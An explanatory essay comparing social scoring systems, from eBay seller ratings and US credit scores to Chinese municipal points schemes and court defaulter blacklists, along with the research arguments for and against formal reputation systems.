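# Algorithmic social scoring of individuals: what separates a bounded reputation system from a state social credit model

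## What a social score is and how scoring systems differ

A social score is a number, rank or label that someone gives a person for conduct or traits, and that others use in deciding how to treat that person. Examples include a driver's average star rating and the three-digit credit score that a bank checks before granting a mortgage. The EU AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, and the European Commission's guidelines on the Act cover numbers, rankings and labels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. China's social credit plans inspired the ban, but Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, points out that public and private bodies in Europe score individuals too.

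A reputation system is a formal procedure that collects records or ratings of someone's past conduct and shows a summary to people deciding whether to deal with them. Online marketplaces made the idea familiar, because buyers there have usually never met the seller and may never deal with them again. Such a system is bounded when its operator confines the data, purpose and consequences to one area of life, limits how long records last, and lets people contest the result. Many reputation systems already stay within one setting. Mac Síthigh and Siems give the example of Uber in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, where a driver's conduct on the job determines whether they can keep driving for the company.

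Social credit is a vaguer term, which in China covers financial credit records, regulatory blacklists, local points schemes and integrity campaigns. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, there is no single national score for individuals, and the original plan did not include one. City and provincial regulations define social credit as keeping one's legal and contractual obligations, but Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, observe that officials gather information under this heading from almost every part of life.

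A seller's rating and a citizen's points total are both social scores. Much of the argument about social scoring is about which design features make them different.

### One score, step by step

Any scoring system needs somebody to choose the criteria, collect the records, weight them, publish the result, act on it and deal with mistakes. Seller ratings on the marketplace eBay are a convenient example because the company documents most of these steps.

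eBay chose the criteria. As eBay's *Seller ratings* sets out, a buyer marks the whole transaction as positive, neutral or negative, and can then give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, postage time and postage charges. Anything else a buyer cares about has to go into a short comment.

eBay's feedback records come mainly from buyers, who can leave a rating up to 60 days after delivery, or after the estimated delivery date if that is earlier. Under eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*, sellers can give buyers only positive ratings. Under UK changes announced in April 2025 in *Updates to Feedback*, eBay itself enters a positive rating seven days after an on-time tracked delivery if the buyer has neither left a rating nor reported a problem. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) distinguishes scores that pool people's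 subjective judgments of one another from scores based on objective measurement, and notes that an operator can mix the two. With the automatic ratings, eBay now mixes them.

The weighting behind a score can be hard to see. The trade site Web Retailer explains in *eBay Feedback* that eBay's positive percentage counts only the last 12 months, leaves out neutral ratings, and ignores repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week. Suppose 200 different buyers rated a seller over the year, with 190 positive ratings, 8 neutral and 2 negative. The percentage is 190 out of 192, or 99.0%. It would be 95% if eBay counted the neutrals. Adding 100 automatic positives would raise the figure to 99.3%, even though no more buyers had expressed a view. This arithmetic doesn't fully support what eBay tells buyers, which is that a score of 99.5% means that 99.5% of those who left feedback had a positive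 experience.

eBay publishes the percentage under the seller's name on every listing. A member can hide the detailed feedback, but eBay's *Feedback profiles* makes clear that anyone who does so cannot sell.

The consequences of a score depend mostly on how other people respond to it. Mac Síthigh and Siems cite research finding that traders with good reputations are more likely to sell their goods, and they add that eBay can exclude members with very low ratings. However, eBay's current *Feedback policy* states that negative or neutral feedback does not affect the company's own assessment of a seller's performance, so feedback affects sellers mainly through buyers' choices. Uber also acted on ratings itself. Evidence in a 2017 British employment case showed that the company deactivated drivers whose average stayed below 4.4 out of 5 after warnings and chances to improve.

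A seller who thinks a comment is mistaken can reply to it, ask the buyer to revise it, or ask eBay to remove it within 90 days of the transaction. eBay lists more than 30 grounds for removal, which cover, for example, a complaint about a stain that the listing had disclosed. They don't cover a buyer's low opinion of the goods, because eBay declines to contradict buyers' opinions. eBay also changes the grounds from time to time. It stopped removing certain complaints about returned goods in the UK in 2025 and in Australia in May 2026, citing regulations against suppressing negative feedback.

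### The features on which systems differ

Mac Síthigh and Siems compare rating systems under eight headings: who drafts the system, whether participation is voluntary, how specific its aim is, whether it yields one score or several, how rigidly others apply the result, how open the algorithm is, who enforces the system and who oversees it. They grade the degree of intervention under each heading as low, medium or high. The scheme is useful, but its grades are open to dispute. Chen and Grossklags applied the same headings to Chinese city scores and gave different grades on four of the eight. Mac Síthigh and Siems had judged the pilot cities' algorithms highly protected, but Chen and Grossklags rated secrecy low to medium because half the cities they sampled published detailed criteria. The headings also leave out how long records last and who can see a score. Describing each feature is safer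 than grading it, and adding two more systems broadens the comparison.

The first system is the American consumer credit score. *What is a credit score?*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes it as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. American Action Forum, a policy institute, says more precisely that it predicts the likelihood of default in the next 24 months. The score does not use acquaintances' opinions. In the FICO score, a widely used version, payment history counts for 35%, total debt for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and types of credit for 10% each, according to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*. The exact formulas are trade secrets, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2005), a consumer organisation. One person has many scores because companies use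 different formulas and data.

Under US law, only those with a valid need, such as a creditor or insurer considering an application, can see the file behind a credit score, according to a summary of consumer rights that Hamilton College distributes. Negative records drop out of the file after some years, but the CFPB's *How long does negative information remain on my credit report?* lists exceptions. For example, an old default can still appear when someone applies for a job paying more than $75,000 a year.

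The other system is a points scheme in a Chinese city of about a million people, which the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied under the pseudonym Meritown. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises their work. Every adult starts with 1,000 points. Officials then apply 389 rules, 124 rewarding conduct and 265 punishing it, and sort people into eight levels from AAA to D. Traffic police and banks supply data, while village and residential committee staff report everyday conduct such as how people dispose of rubbish. Everything counts towards one score, so 300 hours of volunteering (plus 50) cancel out the abuse of a family member (minus 50). A scheme in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, follows the same pattern. The South China Morning Post found villagers' results on public bulletin boards there, as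 it reported in *The complex reality of China's social credit system*.

| Feature | eBay seller rating | US consumer credit score | Municipal points scheme (Meritown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of data | Sales on one site | Loans, bills, debts, bankruptcies | Traffic, finance, petitions to government, volunteering, rubbish disposal and more |
| Observed conduct or inferred traits | Buyers' reports and delivery records | Recorded payments, from which a formula estimates future default | Recorded acts, with points for each |
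| Who sets the criteria | eBay | Scoring companies | Local government |
| Who sees the score | Everyone | The person scored, and firms such as lenders and insurers | Officials; in Rongcheng's villages, everyone |
| What follows, and where | Sales on the site | Loans and interest rates, also insurance and tenancy | Heating discounts, public servants' promotion, police monitoring |
| Declining or leaving | Only by not selling there | No; agencies need no participation | No; every adult has a score |
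| How long records last | 12 months, for the percentage | Seven years for most negative records, up to ten for bankruptcies | A running total that changes with new entries |
| Contesting errors | Reply, or ask for revision or removal | Dispute the report but not the score; correction usually within 30 days | Online appeal |
| State or monopoly operator | A private marketplace | Several private companies | The state |
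| Main sources | eBay | CFPB, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | SCCEI |

The columns run from mild to severe on only some lines. The seller's rating is the most public of the three. An American with a credit history has about as little chance of declining a score as a resident of Meritown, though the score has far smaller consequences for the American. A seller can leave eBay but usually has to rebuild a reputation from nothing, because a rating earned on one site seldom counts on another.

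Meritown is also atypical of Chinese cities, as SCCEI describes its scheme as tracking the widest scope of behaviour of any in the country. Chen and Grossklags counted 56 personal scoring systems, most of which offer rewards, such as parking discounts and library loans without a deposit, and often mention no penalties. The scores in Xiamen and Fuzhou, which Digital Asia Hub examined on site, are voluntary, so Chen and Grossklags overgeneralise when they grade participation as mandatory in every system. MERICS reported in 2022 that pilots using points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had either ended or become voluntary.

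### Two senses of "visible"

People who call a score visible or transparent may mean that the person scored can see it or that everyone can, and a score can be visible in one sense without the other. Until 2017, Uber passengers could see their own rating only with some effort, if at all, while drivers used it to choose whom to pick up. Fuzhou's score is nearly the reverse, since residents can look up their own in a phone app. Facebook confirmed in 2018 that it rated its users' trustworthiness in an internal system, which it used in enforcing its rules.

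People may not know their own score even when scores are fully public. The villages around Rongcheng post the results on a board, but in the city centre a South China Morning Post reporter found few people who had heard of the system, seven years after the government began promoting it.

People who can see their scores may not be able to see how they were calculated. Changde, a city in Hunan province, tells residents that a charitable donation earns them 20 points and that breaking a public smoking ban loses them 30. Hangzhou's residents can look up their scores too, but the city does not disclose the model used to calculate them.

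### What AI adds

A score need not involve AI, or even a computer. In one Rongcheng village, a resident named Yang Qiuyun adds up everyone's points each month on an old calculator, then puts a red star by a name for each point and a flag for every six stars. The South China Morning Post reports awards of 30 points for donating a television to the village meeting room and 10 for having a son in the army in Tibet, so a person's score can depend on a relative's conduct. Some of the app-based city scores use statistical models, but Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes those in Xiamen and Fuzhou as not very different from the FICO model, with other variables.

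AI makes the most difference with unstructured data, meaning text, images or activity logs that nobody has sorted into fields. Tala, a US firm that lends in Africa and Asia, claimed to use up to 10,000 data points per customer, from sources such as social media and smartphone use, to score people with little financial history. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes research on credit models that add an applicant's social network to the financial data, and warns that seemingly neutral inputs can let race or gender influence the result. The Commission's guidelines distinguish between known characteristics, which someone can verify, inferred ones, which a system derives from other data, and predicted ones, which are estimates from patterns. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that the last two may be less accurate and harder to examine.

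Automated scoring can also cover more people with less time and expense. Yang told the newspaper that gathering and tallying the points for a single village left no time for farm work. Hangzhou's score has more than five million registered users, and Xiamen advertises scores that update in real time. Górski notes that automated scoring in lending takes less time and cuts lenders' expenses, which makes it easier for them to lend to more people.

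## The case for formal reputation systems

Supporters of formal reputation systems start from the problem that people often have to deal with strangers. A buyer can't tell an honest seller from a cheat, and a lender can't tell who will repay. Without a record of past conduct, supporters argue, people either refuse to deal or guess, and both harm honest people the most.

### Trading with strangers

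*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave the problem its standard form with a hypothetical used-car market. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

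In fact, no cars sell. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no one buys. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out of the market, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

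Trade resumes in the model once buyers and sellers have the same information, even if neither is certain of a particular car's quality. If buyers have enough money to buy all the cars, the gain is half a unit of value per car. This suggests that an imperfect rating can still do a lot of good by narrowing the gap between what sellers and buyers know.

Individual records also let sellers charge for better quality. When buyers can judge only by the average, a seller who offers something better raises the standing of all sellers and gains little personally. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences as institutions that deal with uncertainty about quality. A seller rating serves much the same purpose for individual sellers too small to have a brand.

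Akerlof also warned that institutions of this kind can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". A marketplace that holds the only record of a seller's honesty has some of that power.

### When helping a stranger pays

Reputation can also support cooperation where there is no sale. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when someone helps a person who will never return the favour, and later gets help from a third party who knows about it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when this is stable.

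Their model pairs people at random and makes one of them the potential donor. The donor can give up an amount *c* to give the other person a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the donor's image score by one and refusing lowers it by one. Some players, the discriminators, help only people whose score is high enough, while defectors never help anyone. The same two people almost never meet again, so direct repayment can't explain the cooperation.

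In a simpler version, each player's image is good or bad depending on the player's last chance to help. A discriminator knows a given person's image with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. Helping can be stable only if

*q* > *c*/*b*.

In rough terms, someone who refuses to help saves *c* now. The next time that person needs help, the potential donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and, if so, withholds *b*, so the expected loss is *q* times *b*. Refusing leaves the person worse off only if that loss is larger than *c*.

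Suppose that helping costs 2 and is worth 10 to the person helped. Then *c*/*b* is 0.2, and donors must know the reputation of more than one person in five. There must also be enough discriminators in the population already, and people must interact often enough. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). In this example, the threshold is 9 rounds if donors know the reputations of a quarter of the people they meet, 2.3 if they know half, and 1.6 if they know nine in ten. Better information therefore makes cooperation possible among people who interact less often.

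Group size matters for the same reason. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act and nobody else heard of it. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group, and a negligible share of a city. A public record removes this limit because people who weren't there can read it.

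The model is less helpful on what the record should contain. It assumes that everyone agrees on what good conduct is, which is rarely true in practice. Its scoring rule is also crude. A player loses a point for refusing to help, whether the person refused is honest or a known cheat, so people who enforce the norm damage their own reputations. A score that included the reason for an act would avoid this, but someone would then have to judge the reasons.

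### What ratings changed on eBay and Airbnb

It is hard to tell from ordinary sales data whether real ratings affect people's choices, because sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. Co-author John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, listed matched pairs of postcard lots over twelve weeks. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history. The goods and the service were the same.

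Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1% more than the new ones, and it sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new ones. These results favour the supporters, but not firmly. The 95% confidence interval for the price difference runs from about 1% less to about 18% more, and the difference in the number of sales could be chance. Some of the premium may also have come from returning customers. People who had previously left feedback for Swanson placed 24% of the bids on his usual identity's lots, counting each bidder once per lot, and 11% of those on the new identities' lots.

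In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings for each, then compared sales with those of identities that had only positive ratings. Contrary to their expectations, the sellers with clean records sold only slightly more in 35 further pairs, 16 lots against 14, with no measurable difference in price.

Buyers had good reason to pay attention to complaints. In an earlier set of eBay data, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales. For similar sellers with exactly one previous neutral or negative rating, the figure was 2.5%. The second figure rests on only seven bad sales out of 280, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers in their experiment didn't click through to the details. The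 listing showed positives minus negatives, and one complaint hardly changes that number. In support, they cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

A good record may also help people overcome others' prejudices. In *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users*, Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues (2017) recruited 8,906 Airbnb users for an online game, and 6,714 finished it. Each player had 100 credits to keep or to invest in any of five strangers. The game tripled any investment, and the stranger could supposedly return a share or keep everything, so the size of an investment indicated trust. Players who ended up with more credits had a better chance of winning one of a hundred $100 prizes.

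The researchers invented the strangers and varied how many of four traits each shared with the player: age group, gender, marital status and home state. When reputations were similar, players invested more in people like themselves. In one version of the game, a stranger who differed on all four traits had the best reputation of the five and received the largest average investment, about 15 credits more than the stranger who matched the player on everything. In the other version, a stranger who differed on all four traits and had the worst reputation received about 6 credits less than an equally different one with an ordinary reputation.

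Abrahao and colleagues then looked at a million real requests to stay. Hosts with higher ratings and more reviews attracted guests who differed from them more in age and gender. This fits the experiment, but it is only a correlation, and one author worked as a data scientist at Airbnb.

Neither analysis tested race. The paper acknowledges that traits guests can infer from a photograph, such as race or religion, might have even greater effects. Abrahao went further in an interview with Stanford News (2017), saying that platforms' tools can make markets fairer, "especially to users from underrepresented minorities". That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* also raises a problem with relying on ratings for this purpose, which is that the people who give them may be biased. A prejudiced guest who marks a host down makes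 the host look less reliable to everyone, including unprejudiced guests. And a new host has no rating, so the first few guests have only the photograph and the profile to go on.

### Records in place of stereotypes

The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz makes the most ambitious version of this argument. His *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2008) argues that privacy laws can worsen discrimination, because people who lack information about an individual often rely on their beliefs about that individual's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Strahilevitz argues that publishing accurate individual records can reduce it. Akerlof described the same problem in 1970, writing that an employer with no better evidence may use race as an indicator of schooling and ability, and that credible school grades could replace it.

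Strahilevitz relies mainly on a survey by Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who asked American employers about their most recent hire. Among employers who checked criminal records, 24% had hired a Black worker, compared with 14.8% of those who didn't check. The gap was larger among employers who said they would not hire people with criminal records, as one would expect if those who didn't check were using race to guess who had a record. Holzer, Raphael and Stoll found the same pattern after allowing for the racial mix of applicants.

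Other evidence that Strahilevitz reviews is mixed. Keith Finlay found that young Black men's employment was about 2% lower in states that put criminal records online, while Shawn Bushway, using nearly the same data, found higher wages for Black workers in the states with the easiest access to records. Strahilevitz gives little weight to either finding because private firms sell cheap national record searches to employers in every state.

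A stronger test became possible later, when many American states and cities adopted "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such rules took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

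At employers that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants went from getting 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants to getting 43% more. According to a research brief by Agan and Starr, Black applicants without records received fewer callbacks after the change, and white applicants with records received more. The researchers think employers were acting on exaggerated impressions of how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, employers replaced the record with a guess that was unfair to individuals and inaccurate about the group.

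This is good evidence for the mechanism Strahilevitz described, though it covers only the first stage of hiring. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, employers usually run background checks last, when they are otherwise ready to hire, so the rules mostly delay the information. Studies of actual employment have produced conflicting results. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without degrees were less likely to have jobs after the rules came in, while Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the rules helped low-skilled Black workers. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* notes that the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, published a critique of the unfavourable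 studies. Liu (2024) argues that a restriction can also draw employers' attention to the forbidden information and lead them to look for it elsewhere.

Disclosure also hurts some applicants. In Agan and Starr's experiment, employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call an applicant without one. Bringing the question back would help Black applicants with clean records but hurt people with convictions, some of whom committed a minor offence long ago. Raphael, who co-wrote the employer survey, later added that the value of open records depends on how long a conviction predicts someone's conduct. The argument for showing a record is therefore weaker for old records, and a system that deletes them after a suitable period loses little of the benefit.

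Strahilevitz himself sets two conditions. First, people who discriminate because they lack information must greatly outnumber those who do so out of hostility, because a hostile employer who knows a lot about an applicant can always find a respectable reason to reject them. Second, the records must be accurate, and he suggests letting people see their own and dispute mistakes. He also accepts that some facts should be treated differently, such as HIV status, since American law protects people with HIV from discrimination.

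Even with these conditions, Strahilevitz's argument fits poorly with a bounded system. He proposes that governments might subsidise clearing houses for past employers' evaluations, and might publish military and bankruptcy records for employers, landlords and others to use. An employer could then consider an applicant's debts or army service. Strahilevitz favours moving information between areas of life whenever it might displace a stereotype, which goes well beyond Akerlof's requirement that a car buyer can learn about cars and their sellers. Agan and Starr's results don't show how far this sharing should go, because they tested one fact from a court record, which an employer can verify and an applicant can dispute, rather than a total that mixes convictions with unpaid bills and volunteering.

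### The comparison with gossip

People without formal records can also ask around, and this gossip is an informal reputation system. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that language helped cooperation evolve partly because it let people learn about others they had never dealt with. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay, but thought twice about strangers unless he could find out all about them.

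Supporters of formal systems can fairly argue that gossip is unfair to the people it concerns, because it has no stated criteria and no appeal. Someone with a reputation for dishonesty may never learn who started the story or what would put it right. An eBay seller can at least see a complaint and contest it. Gossip is also unreliable. Resnick and colleagues observe that word of mouth loses a great deal of information and that different buyers hear different things about the same seller.

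Informal reputation also tends to favour insiders. Akerlof describes how outside investors in Indian industry risked losing their money to cheats, so finance often came from within a single community, whose members could use family and communal ties to encourage honesty. Honest outsiders had little chance of proving their honesty. A written record that anyone can check is most valuable to such people.

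One advantage of gossip over formal systems is that it doesn't travel as far or last as long. People forget, and someone with a poor name in one town can start again in another. Strahilevitz told the University of Chicago Magazine that databases and social networks are "almost a return" to small-town America, where everybody knew everybody else's business. Nobody can move away from a national database, however. A formal record is therefore an improvement on gossip only if people can read its criteria and correct its mistakes. A score that people can neither see nor challenge would be as opaque as gossip and harder to escape. Hangzhou's city score, whose model the city keeps secret, meets these conditions less well than an eBay rating does.

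### Track records and AI

People today mostly judge public figures' reliability by impression, even though many of those figures' predictions are on record. Forecasting contests show how a more formal record could work. Many use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. If a commentator makes ten predictions, gives each an 80% chance, and eight come true, her score is 0.16. If she had called all ten certain, it would be 0.20, because the score penalizes confident misses heavily. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

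Language models make it practical to extend such scoring to people who never entered a forecasting contest, by searching years of their speeches and articles for predictions and comparing them with events. The supporters' argument applies well here because the conduct is already public, the predictions are judged against what happened, and a good record could help an unknown analyst get a hearing over a famous one.

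Few public statements include a probability or a deadline, which makes them hard to score. When a minister says that inflation "should ease soon", the score depends partly on how the model interprets the statement. Commentators also choose what to predict, so one who sticks to easy questions can outscore a better forecaster who takes on hard ones. A fair system would compare people on the same questions, show every quotation used in the score, and let them dispute how their statements were interpreted. It would also have to present the score as a record of predictions on a given subject, since being right about inflation is weak evidence of being right about wars and no evidence of being honest.

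## The Chinese state's case for social credit, and how the system works

Chinese officials start from the problem Akerlof described. Within a generation, people who had dealt mostly with acquaintances were buying food and medicine from strangers and borrowing money from them. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, connects the programme to that change and to public anger over counterfeit food, unsafe factories, fraud and academic misconduct. The government responds by keeping the records itself and using them to enforce the law as well as to inform people.

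### The official case

MERICS traces the programme to the early 1990s, when officials wanted banks to lend to rural people and small firms that had no documented financial history. The aims widened after 2011. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan running to 2020 that covered government bodies, businesses, courts and society at large.

The plan's supporters had three complaints. Consumers and businesses couldn't trust one another. People who won a lawsuit often couldn't collect, because debtors who had the money could refuse to pay. And regulators worked separately, so a company that broke food safety rules in one place could move and do it again. Supporters reasoned that if agencies shared their records and acted on one another's findings, offenders couldn't escape their records by starting again elsewhere.

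The current statement of policy is the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), which the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued that March. Its 23 measures are meant to promote a unified national market with fair competition. Eleven years after the first plan, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads much of the programme, conceded in a summary that the State Council published that the rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information.

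The Chinese state's case for social credit is more ordinary than its reputation abroad suggests. In *Shaming the Untrustworthy and Paths to Relief in China's Social Credit System*, Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu (2023) found that most of those whom officials publicly name are companies, and that almost all of the people and firms named have broken a law or ignored a court order. They compare the practice to the US workplace safety regulator's naming of offending employers on Twitter. Other governments also use publicity when they lack the staff to inspect everyone.

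China's version differs in that it also passes moral judgment on people. The State Council's 2014 plan called on officials to "shape social deterrence through social moral condemnation". When an agency publishes a restaurant's hygiene violations, it tells diners about the kitchen, but putting the owner on a list of "seriously untrustworthy" people invites everyone to distrust the owner in general, even though the agency has evidence only about the kitchen.

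### Five things under one name

The central bank's credit records are the part of the social credit system most like an American credit report. The People's Bank of China keeps a national database of people's borrowing and repayment, which lenders consult, mainly to decide on loans. The 2025 Opinions support the bank in collecting information from the financial sector.

Regulatory blacklists are much broader. Courts and ministries each keep lists of serious offenders in their own field. The official 2025 catalogue includes about forty of these lists, for offences such as withholding migrant workers' wages, evading military service, cheating to obtain public housing and committing telecom fraud. "Redlists" name people and firms with good records.

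The blacklists are distinctive because they use joint punishment, in which an offence recorded by one agency brings restrictions from others. Officials' slogan for this, in Kuo's translation, is "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere". Agencies arranged it through memorandums of understanding, in which each signatory agreed to act on another's list. The Supreme People's Court, for example, signed one with 44 other agencies. Kuo counts 51 national memorandums, with none signed since 2019.

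The legal scholar Peng Chun, whose analysis Kuo summarises, found fewer new rules in these memorandums than the slogan implies. Of the 226 kinds of conduct that could trigger joint punishment, 214 were already illegal, and the other 12 were breaches of contract that had previously led only to civil liability. About 91% of the punishments repeated or spelled out existing law. The other 9% were new requirements that ministries had imposed without legislation, such as staying off a blacklist to qualify for a permit. Repeating existing law can also do harm, because a punishment that was once a remote possibility becomes routine when 45 agencies share a list.

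In practice, data sharing is poor. MERICS cites an estimate that only 10% to 25% of records from various sectoral blacklists reach the central databases. It also found that the lists cover few people. In 28 model cities, officials had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equivalent to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people or firms that had failed to obey a court judgment.

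Local governments run the points schemes. Rongcheng's is the best known, and Meritown's is an extreme case. City scores elsewhere have attracted little interest. MERICS reported that about 5% of Xiamen's residents and 1.5% of Wuhu's had activated their accounts.

In integrity campaigns, officials put on publicity months, honour "stars of integrity" and announce crackdowns on particular kinds of dishonesty, but assign no scores. The central government gives cities a reason to hold these campaigns. Under the 2019 criteria for model social credit cities, a city could earn up to two points for publicity activities and up to two more for campaigns in 20 problem areas, at 0.1 points per area.

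The last part, Sesame Credit, is a commercial score that Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, offers to users of its payment app Alipay. A high score can let them rent things without a deposit. According to MERICS, the government at first expected technology companies to help build the official system, but later excluded them because it feared side effects and a public backlash.

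The belief in one national score probably comes from confusing separate schemes. Sesame Credit gives a person a three-digit number, Rongcheng deducts points for misconduct, and the courts stop people from boarding planes. The courts impose flight bans because of unpaid judgments, regardless of a person's score in any app or city, but a reader who sees all three schemes in one news story could easily conclude that a low score leads to a ban. The official vocabulary adds to the confusion, because every Chinese citizen has a unique 18-digit "social credit code", which is their identity card number and not a rating.

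### One debtor on the court list

The court defaulter list is the part of the system most likely to change an individual's life. Suppose a restaurant owner owes a supplier 200,000 yuan. The supplier sues and wins, the owner misses the payment deadline, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment.

The court can list her only on the grounds set out in the *National Basic List of Punishment Measures for Dishonesty* (2025), which the NDRC and the central bank issued. She must have refused to pay despite having the means, or have done one of five other things: obstructed the court with forged evidence, violence or threats; hidden assets or staged a sham lawsuit to avoid paying; broken the rules on declaring her property; defied an order limiting her spending; or abandoned a repayment settlement without good reason. An owner who simply can't pay should stay off the list, provided she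 declares what she has.

Once the court lists her, she can't fly, take a soft sleeper on a train or ride the fastest trains in any class. She can't spend heavily at starred hotels, nightclubs or golf courses, buy property, go on holiday or send her children to expensive private schools. The civil service, state-owned companies and public institutions can't hire her. The authorities can stop her from leaving the country. Banks can see the listing and may refuse her a loan.

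These restrictions differ in how closely they relate to the debt. She could use the money she would have spent on flights or school fees to pay the supplier. A ban on public employment frees up no money for the debt and could leave her less able to pay it. The school rule affects children who owe nothing, and MERICS found public schools that refused places to pupils whose parents were on the list, which the rule doesn't authorise.

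The court also publishes her name, gender, age and identity number. Kuo describes courts that displayed defaulters' photographs on buses and station screens, made short videos about them for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and had telephone companies change the defaulters' ringtones so that callers would hear that the person was on the defaulter list and should be urged to pay.

She can usually get off the list by paying. The Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules require the court to delete her entry within three working days after she complies with the judgment. Listings on most grounds other than plain refusal to comply last two years, though the court can extend the term for violence or repeated misconduct and shorten it if she cooperates. If she thinks the listing is wrong, she can ask the court to correct it, but her name stays on the list while the court decides. Klöber (2023)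 notes in *Rules for Ensuring the Accuracy of Social Credit Data* that the Supreme People's Court expressly rules out suspending a listing during an objection, even though the State Council has called for suspension.

Other agencies must then lift their restrictions too. Klöber found few rules on how a correction should reach everyone who holds the old record, and screenshots of that record can't be withdrawn. The size of the debt makes little difference. MERICS describes a case in which failing to pay about 600 yuan led to the same blacklist as defaulting on loans of a billion.

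A debtor who thinks another agency has listed her unlawfully can sue, but von Blomberg and Yu found that courts seldom help. Plaintiffs often can't tell whether to sue the agency that listed them or the one that imposed the restriction, and judges have sent them from one to the other. Courts have also held that publishing a name is disclosure, not punishment. An investment company in Hangzhou lost on that ground at three levels of court, although 24 months on a list had in effect ended its business. Plaintiffs have occasionally won on procedure. A court in Deyang ordered an agency to delete a record because the agency had given the person no warning or hearing.

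### Rongcheng's points and grades

Rongcheng's scheme shows how a city can turn such records into a score, and how far it can retreat. The city declared 2012 its "Year of Credit Construction", launched the scheme two years later and issued detailed rules in 2016. Everyone began with 1,000 points. Kuo counts 570 grounds for losing points and 150 for gaining them, which produced these grades:

| Grade | Points under the 2016 rules | Consequences |
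|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1,050 or more | Rewards |
| AA | 1,030 to 1,049 | Rewards |
| A | 960 to 1,029 | The normal grade, where everyone starts |
| B | 850 to 959 | Reminders, interviews and closer supervision |
| C | 600 to 849 | Loss of subsidies and honours, more inspections, limits on loans and public jobs |
| D | Below 600 | As for C |

Some conduct determined a person's grade regardless of their points. Drunk driving led to a B, police detention or expulsion from the Communist Party to a C, and a place on the court defaulter list to a D. People on the defaulter list were therefore punished twice for the same debt, through the list's own restrictions and the city's.

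The central government then intervened through the NDRC, which by July 2019 had told cities that they could use personal scores to give rewards but not to impose punishments, and that no one could be denied basic public services or legal rights because of a low score. Rongcheng rewrote its rules in 2021. It banned joint punishment based on scores, let residents opt out of being scored, and cut the grounds for losing points to 70, with 30 blacklists counted separately. It also began to require an official finding before deducting points. A borrower with an unpaid loan, for example, now loses points only if they also defy a court or agency that has confirmed the debt. The city stopped giving points for donating blood.

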